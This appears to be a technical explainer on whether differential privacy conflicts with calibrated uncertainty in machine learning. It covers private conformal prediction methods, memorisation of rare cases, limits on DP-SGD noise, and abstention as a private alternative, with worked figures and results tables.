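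## Do privacy and reliable uncertainty conflict in principle?

Privacy and reliable uncertainty mostly don't conflict in principle. A model can satisfy a strict DP guarantee and still be well calibrated, and it can return sets of possible answers with a guaranteed error rate with little loss of usefulness. But DP provably limits what a model can learn about cases that appear only a few times in its data. A model could abstain on those cases instead of getting them wrong, although networks trained with DP-SGD don't do this reliably.

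### The case for compatibility

Calibration alone is easy to combine with DP. A model that predicts the same slightly noisy base rate for every patient is private and almost perfectly calibrated, but it is useless because it doesn't distinguish between patients. It is harder to determine how well a private model can distinguish between them while staying calibrated.

Kulynych, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *What You See Is What You Get*, give a general reason for optimism: a private training algorithm produces models that behave alike on training data and on new data. Imagine replacing one patient's training record with someone else's. The patient is now new to the model, but under DP the swap can barely change the probability of any outcome. Take any quantity between 0 and 1, such as the share of answers that are wrong despite a confidence above 0.9. Its expected values on training data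 and on new data can differ by at most

(e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1).

If δ is negligible, this bound on the gap between training and test data is 0.05 at ε = 0.1, 0.46 at ε = 1 and 0.9993 at ε = 8, so it barely limits the gap at the budgets common in deep learning. The real gap can be much smaller. Zhang and colleagues found that their private QNLI model was badly calibrated on training and test data alike. A model that behaves similarly on both can still be miscalibrated, though the error is easier to detect.

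Correcting such an error is also cheap, because private temperature scaling has only one number to estimate.

### How prediction sets work

Prediction sets allow a cleaner test, because they come with a theorem about their error rate and the cost of privacy appears in it explicitly. The standard method, split conformal prediction, works with any classifier. For a target of 90%:

1. Set aside 1,000 labelled cases that the model did not train on.
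2. Give each case a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true answer.
3. Sort the scores and take the 901st smallest as the threshold.
4. For a new patient, return every answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 0.85, so a set includes every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.15. If the model gives an X-ray 0.60 for viral pneumonia, 0.30 for bacterial pneumonia and 0.10 for healthy, the set contains both kinds of pneumonia. If it gives another X-ray 0.97 for healthy, the set contains only "healthy".

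If the new patient comes from the same population as the 1,000 calibration cases, the patient's score is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined order. It falls in the first 901 with a probability of 901/1,001, or just over 90%. (Ties can only raise this.)

The argument uses only the order of the scores, so it also holds for an overconfident model. The clipped pneumonia model gave everybody a probability of 0.975, although only 80% were sick. Its scores are 0.025 for sick patients and 0.975 for healthy ones, and the 901st smallest is 0.975, so every set contains both answers. A calibrated version that gives everybody 0.8 produces the same sets. The sets are large because neither model separates sick patients from healthy ones.

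A weak model therefore produces larger sets, but their coverage stays at 90% or more. That figure is an average over patients, so a method can also reach 90% by covering 95% of the cases in four-fifths of the population and 70% in the rest.

### Making the sets private

The threshold is one real patient's score, so publishing it exactly can leak information. *Private Prediction Sets* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) points out that training the model privately doesn't prevent this, because the calibration cases were never part of the training data.

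The threshold is easy to estimate privately because adding or removing one record changes the number of scores below any value by at most one. Suppose the noise causes an error of 20 ranks, so that the hospital uses the 881st or the 921st score instead of the 901st. The sets' coverage is then 88.0% or 92.0%, two points from the target. With 10,000 calibration cases, the same error shifts coverage by only 0.2 points.

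Angelopoulos and colleagues divide the range of scores into bins and pick a bin edge at random, strongly favouring edges near the target rank. They also aim above 90%, by enough that the noise cannot bring the true set coverage below it. By their formula, with 1,000 calibration cases, 1,000 bins and ε = 1, the method aims at about the 93rd percentile of the scores. With 30,000 cases it aims at about the 90.2nd. With 1,000 cases and ε = 0.1, the allowance for noise is so large that every answer goes into every set. (These figures set γ, a free parameter of the method, to 0.01.)

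Angelopoulos and colleagues combined private and ordinary training with private and ordinary calibration on CIFAR-10 to find out which step suffers more from privacy. The private model had an accuracy of 67% at ε = 8, and the ordinary one 73%. With 5,000 calibration images, private training noticeably enlarged the prediction sets, while private calibration hardly changed their size.

Romanus and Molinari (2025), in *Differentially Private Conformal Prediction via Quantile Binary Search*, look for the threshold by repeated halving. Their method counts the scores below the midpoint of the range, adds noise to the count, and continues in the upper half if the result is below the target rank and in the lower half otherwise. It makes no allowance for noise, so set coverage can fall slightly below 90%. If the rank error is at most τ and there are n calibration cases, they prove that the shortfall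 is at most

τ / (n + 1).

In a simulation with two possible answers and 2,400 calibration cases, these were the results:

| Stated budget | Set coverage, Angelopoulos | Average set size, Angelopoulos | Set coverage, Romanus | Average set size, Romanus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100.0% | 2.00 | 90.0% | 1.40 |
| 1 | 92.2% | 1.48 | 90.0% | 1.40 |
| 10 | 90.2% | 1.41 | 90.0% | 1.40 |

The comparison at small budgets is probably unfair. Romanus and Molinari state their guarantee in a different version of DP, with parameter ρ, and appear to treat ρ as ε. By the conversion in their paper, ρ = 0.1 corresponds to an ε of about 2.2 at δ = 10⁻⁵, a much weaker guarantee than the ε = 0.1 that the other method had to meet. The lack of an allowance for noise also matters when data are scarce. With only 24 calibration cases, set coverage was 85.3%.

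### When nobody may see the labels

These methods assume that patients trust the hospital with their records. Local differential privacy is stricter, because each person randomises their own data before sending it. *Privacy-Preserving Conformal Prediction Under Local Differential Privacy* (Penso, Goldberger and colleagues, 2025) presents two ways to build prediction sets under this rule.

In the first, each person sends the image openly but randomises the label. With 11 possible labels and ε = 4, the true label survives about 85% of the time, and otherwise one of the other ten takes its place. This is equivalent to replacing 17% of labels with a random draw from all 11. Suppose that a threshold covers 78% of the received labels, and the sets contain 20% of all labels on average. The set coverage for true labels is then about

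(0.78 − 0.17 × 0.20) / 0.83 = 0.90.

The second method hides the image too. Each person computes their own score and answers one question about it, such as whether it is below 0.5. To protect privacy, some answers are deliberately made wrong at random. Each question goes to a different group, so this method needs far more people.

Penso and colleagues guarantee 90% minus a margin, with high probability, or they can add the margin to the target. At ε = 4, these were the results on abdominal scans (about 2,400 calibration images) and kidney cells (about 24,000):

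| Method | Scans: set coverage | Scans: set size | Cells: set coverage | Cells: set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 90.0% | 1.18 | 90.0% | 5.55 |
| Randomised labels | 92.0% | 1.30 | 90.0% | 5.54 |
| Randomised answers about scores | 82.4% | 0.95 | 95.4% | 6.12 |
| Randomised labels, with margin | 95.2% | 1.63 | 91.7% | 5.71 |
| Randomised answers, with margin | 98.2% | 2.47 | 95.4% | 6.12 |

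On the small dataset, hiding everything while keeping the guarantee doubled the size of the prediction sets. With ten times as many images, randomising only the labels barely enlarged them. Local privacy therefore enlarges the sets much more than letting a trusted hospital hold the data, but the effect again shrinks as the dataset grows.

### What DP alone guarantees

All the methods so far reserve some records for calibration, which leaves fewer for training. Using the same records for both is risky without DP, because a model gives unusually good scores to records it has trained on. When Cho and Awan (2026) did this with images of blood cells in *Beyond Data Splitting*, set coverage fell to 83.3%. DP should reduce the problem because it makes a model behave similarly on training data and new data, and they prove exactly how much DP guarantees.

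Suppose that set coverage would be at least 90% if the new patient's record had been in the data. Taking the record out is a change of one record. Under pure DP (δ = 0), the 10% chance of missing the true answer can grow by a factor of at most e^ε, and the 90% chance of including it can shrink by a factor of at most e^ε. For a target error rate α, set coverage is therefore at least the larger of

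1 − e^ε α and e^(−ε) (1 − α).

| ε | Guaranteed set coverage for a 90% target |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 88.9% |
| 0.5 | 83.5% |
| 1 | 72.8% |
| 2 | 26.1% |
| 8 | 0.03% |

DP alone does not guarantee coverage above this floor. Cho and Awan construct a private procedure whose set coverage comes arbitrarily close to it. The procedure uses a noisy table of counts in which the new patient's own record determines whether the set contains the true label.

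Private models can still have reliable prediction sets at ε = 8, despite the floor. A hospital that calibrates on records not used in training keeps its 90% guarantee at any ε, because the calibration cases and the new patient are all equally new to the model. Ordinary training methods also give much better coverage than the constructed one. Cho and Awan prove that coverage approaches 90% as the data grow if adding one record changes the model only slightly and the scores change smoothly with the model. In their blood-cell experiment at ε = 2, coverage was 90.0%, compared with a floor of 26.1%.

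Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Conformal Prediction*, also reuse the training data, but they choose a stricter target to make up for the possible loss. They replace α with

e^(−ε) (α − δ),

where ε and δ are the budget for training. At ε = 1, a hospital that wants 90% has to aim for 96.3%. At ε = 8 it has to aim for 99.997%, which would put nearly every answer into every set. Once the threshold is private too, their proof needs two more assumptions: that the noise doesn't favour low thresholds on average, and that every threshold it might pick is valid for the model in question.

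Reusing data has a modest benefit. Wu and colleagues report much shorter prediction intervals than the split method at a total ε of 0.1, but they gave each half of the split data only half of the privacy budget. The halves share no records, so each could have used the full budget. Cho and Awan gave the split method its full budget. Compared with that method, the less cautious version of their own produced intervals for house prices that were 6–7% narrower, and sets for blood cells that were 2.4% smaller at ε = 1 and 0.9% smaller at ε = 2.

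At ε = 0.5, their blood-cell sets averaged 4.2 cell types, compared with 2.6 for the split method. In 9 of the 30 runs, the threshold hit its maximum and every set contained all eight types. The other 21 runs must have averaged about 2.6, so the larger average came from the runs in which the threshold search failed completely.

| Method | Who sees the raw data | Same records for training and calibration | Guarantee for a 90% target |
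|---|---|---|---|
| Angelopoulos and colleagues | A trusted organisation | No | At least 90% |
| Romanus and Molinari | A trusted organisation | No | 90%, minus a margin for the rank error |
| Penso and colleagues | Only each person, though one version reveals the images | No | 90% minus a margin, with high probability, or a higher target |
| Wu and colleagues | A trusted organisation | Yes | At least 90%, under two extra assumptions |
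| Cho and Awan | A trusted organisation | Yes | The floor from DP alone; near 90% with enough data, under extra assumptions |

### The case for conflict

The error that privacy adds shrinks in all these results because they concern averages over many people. Some cases are so rare that even a large dataset contains only one or two of them. Feldman (2020) shows in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that a model may have to memorise such cases to be as accurate as possible.

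Here is an invented example. A hospital has 10,000 records, and each patient's type is visible. There are 75 common types, each covering 1% of patients, and 5,000 rare types, each covering one patient in 20,000. The rare types together make up a quarter of all patients. Every type has one correct diagnosis out of ten, and knowing the diagnosis for one type doesn't help with any other. The rare types will be spread like this:

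| Appearances in the data | Share of rare types | Share of all new patients |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 15.2% |
| One | 30% | 7.6% |
| Two or more | 9% | 2.3% |

A model that memorises the types that appear only once in its training data will correctly diagnose the 7.6% of new patients who have those types. A model that has to guess will be right for about one in ten of these patients. In Feldman's simplest setting, each single-record type that the model gets wrong adds that type's expected frequency to the error rate. Here, about 1,500 such types each have a frequency of 1/20,000, which gives the same 7.6%.

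DP rules out this kind of memorising when ε is small. Without the record, the model has a 10% chance of the right diagnosis. With it, the chance is at most e^ε × 10% (plus δ), which is 27% at ε = 1. A private model that has to answer every question therefore loses at least 5.5 percentage points of accuracy compared with one that memorises. At ε = 8 there is practically no limit, since the model could be right more than 99.9% of the time and still satisfy DP.

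The argument requires many types that are each rare but together common. If the hospital collected 100 times as many records of the same 5,000 types, each type would appear about 50 times, and a private model could learn them all.

Rare types are unlikely to be spread evenly across groups of people. In *How Unfair Is Private Learning?*, Sanyal, Hu and Yang (2022) prove that when data have a long tail of rare types, an algorithm cannot be private, accurate overall and highly accurate on minority subpopulations all at once. They also show that giving up some overall accuracy can improve fairness, even under strict privacy.

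### A limit on DP-SGD

Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, prove a limit of a different kind, which applies to the training method. If DP-SGD goes through the data once in M steps, the noise multiplier σ has to be at least

1 / √(2 ln M),

or an attacker can tell fairly well whether a given record was in the data.

The attacker in this proof sees every noisy update and knows everything except whether the record was in the training data. After rescaling, the noise in each update has a standard deviation of 1, and the record, if present, adds 1/σ to one update. Among M updates of pure noise, the largest value is typically about √(2 ln M). If 1/σ exceeds this, the update containing the record tends to stand out. For CIFAR-10 with batches of 128, M is 390 and the lowest permissible σ is 0.29. Below that, the attacker's false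 alarm and miss rates add up to at most 0.56, compared with 1 for guessing.

To see what this noise does in practice, they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 25 epochs:

| Batch size | σ at the limit | Accuracy without clipping and noise | Accuracy with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.29 | 82.2% | 43.4% |
| 512 | 0.33 | 79.5% | 61.9% |
| 4,096 | 0.45 | 54.5% | 48.3% |

Privacy is poor even at this noise level. In the first row, ε is at least 219 after 25 epochs, so a meaningful guarantee needs even more noise.

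The limit on σ is proved, but the loss of accuracy was only measured, and it depends heavily on the settings. Ertan and van Dijk chose the optimiser's settings for ordinary training and used the same ones for private training. The loss also shrinks as batches grow. VaultGemma, which used very large batches, trained successfully at more than twice the σ in the first row.

They attribute the limit to the assumption that an attacker sees every update, and don't consider private learning infeasible. Their experiments measure accuracy, so they don't show how the noise affects calibration or abstention.

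### Abstaining on rare cases

Feldman's argument counts wrong answers and gives the model no way to decline. If it could abstain, the hospital in the example could run a very simple private system:

1. Count the records of each type that appears in the data.
2. Add Laplace noise of scale 1/ε to each count.
3. List a type as known, with its diagnosis, only if the noisy count exceeds a threshold.
4. Answer for patients of known types and abstain on everybody else.

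The threshold has to be high enough that a type with a single record almost never gets onto the list, because its presence there would reveal that the record exists. With one record, the chance of passing a threshold t is ½ e^(−ε(t − 1)). Setting this equal to δ gives

t = 1 + ln(1/(2δ)) / ε.

For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the threshold is about 14. The next table compares this rule with the best that any private method could do at the same budget, provided that it never lists a type that is absent from the data:

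| Records of the type | Chance of being listed, noisy count | Highest possible chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 0.005% | 0.009% |
| 10 | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| 14 | 44% | 70% |
| 20 | 99.9% | Nearly 100% |

(The last column follows from applying the definition of DP once for each record. With k records, the chance is at most δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).)

The simple rule is therefore close to optimal, and the inability to recognise a type with ten records or fewer results from this privacy budget. But it doesn't have to cause any mistakes. In the example, each common type has about 100 records and gets onto the list almost certainly, while practically no rare type does. The private system answers for 75% of patients. A system without privacy could also answer for every rare type it has seen at least once, which raises its answer rate to 85%. Privacy lowers the answer rate by ten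 percentage points, but accuracy on the released answers stays at 100%.

The system could also stay calibrated without abstaining by giving every patient of an unlisted type a random diagnosis with a stated confidence of 10%. When patients of a common type have different diseases, noisy counts give good probabilities. If 800 of 1,000 patients of one type have pneumonia, the noise at ε = 1 shifts the estimated share by about 0.1 percentage points.

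Abstention doesn't remove the unfairness, though. If 90% of one group's patients belong to common types but only 40% of another's do, patients in the second group get a right answer less than half as often. The other 60% have to wait for a doctor.

### Why DP-SGD does worse

The noisy count has an advantage over any real classifier because each patient's type is already in the record, whereas a network has to learn which X-rays belong together. But several of the network's weaknesses come from the training method rather than from DP.

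Under the count, every type is unknown until enough records show otherwise. A classifier has no such default, so its prediction for a rare input depends on what it learned from common ones. DP prevented the private logistic regressions from learning the lone outlier's label, but it didn't require them to assign the wrong label a high probability.

The count also keeps a separate number for each type, so the noise on one doesn't affect the others. A network stores what it learns in shared parameters, so the noise affects every type, and clipping often further weakens the signal from rare ones. The difference can be large. At ε = 13, GPT-2 failed to learn facts that appeared 60 times per epoch, while a noisy count with the same ε and δ = 10⁻⁶ would list a fact with three copies.

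A developer could give a network the missing default by using a second network, trained on public data, to sort the training images into groups. The developer would add noise to the count of private records in each group, and the first network would abstain on new images from groups with low counts. The counts would use part of the privacy budget. The method would fail if the second network grouped rare cases with common ones, such as X-rays of an unusual infection with X-rays of ordinary pneumonia.

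### Which losses are unavoidable

The proofs cover fewer of the measured losses than the word "trade-off" suggests, and most of what they do cover depends strongly on ε:

| Loss | Unavoidable under DP? |
|---|---|
| Failure to recognise types with very few records | Yes. At δ = 10⁻⁶, this means up to about ten records at ε = 1, but only one or two at ε = 8 |
| Lower accuracy when a model has to answer everything | Yes, if ε is small and rare types are common enough in total |
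| Fewer answers for groups with many rare types | Yes, under the same conditions |
| Set coverage well below the target | No. Separate calibration records prevent it |
| Larger prediction sets | Partly. Private calibration adds little if there are enough records, and the rest depends on how much accuracy training loses |
| The minimum noise in DP-SGD | Only for DP-SGD, against an attacker who sees every update |
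| Overconfidence caused by clipping | No |
| Confident mistakes on rare cases | No. A private system can abstain on them or state a low confidence |

Most of the calibration measurements on text and image classifiers used ε = 8. At that budget, the threshold for the noisy count falls to 2.6, and a type with three records gets onto the list 97% of the time. Under DP, a private model could therefore learn nearly everything an ordinary one learns, except types with only one or two records. The measured losses in accuracy, calibration and abstention at ε = 8 are much larger than this limit can explain, so most of them probably come from DP-SGD.
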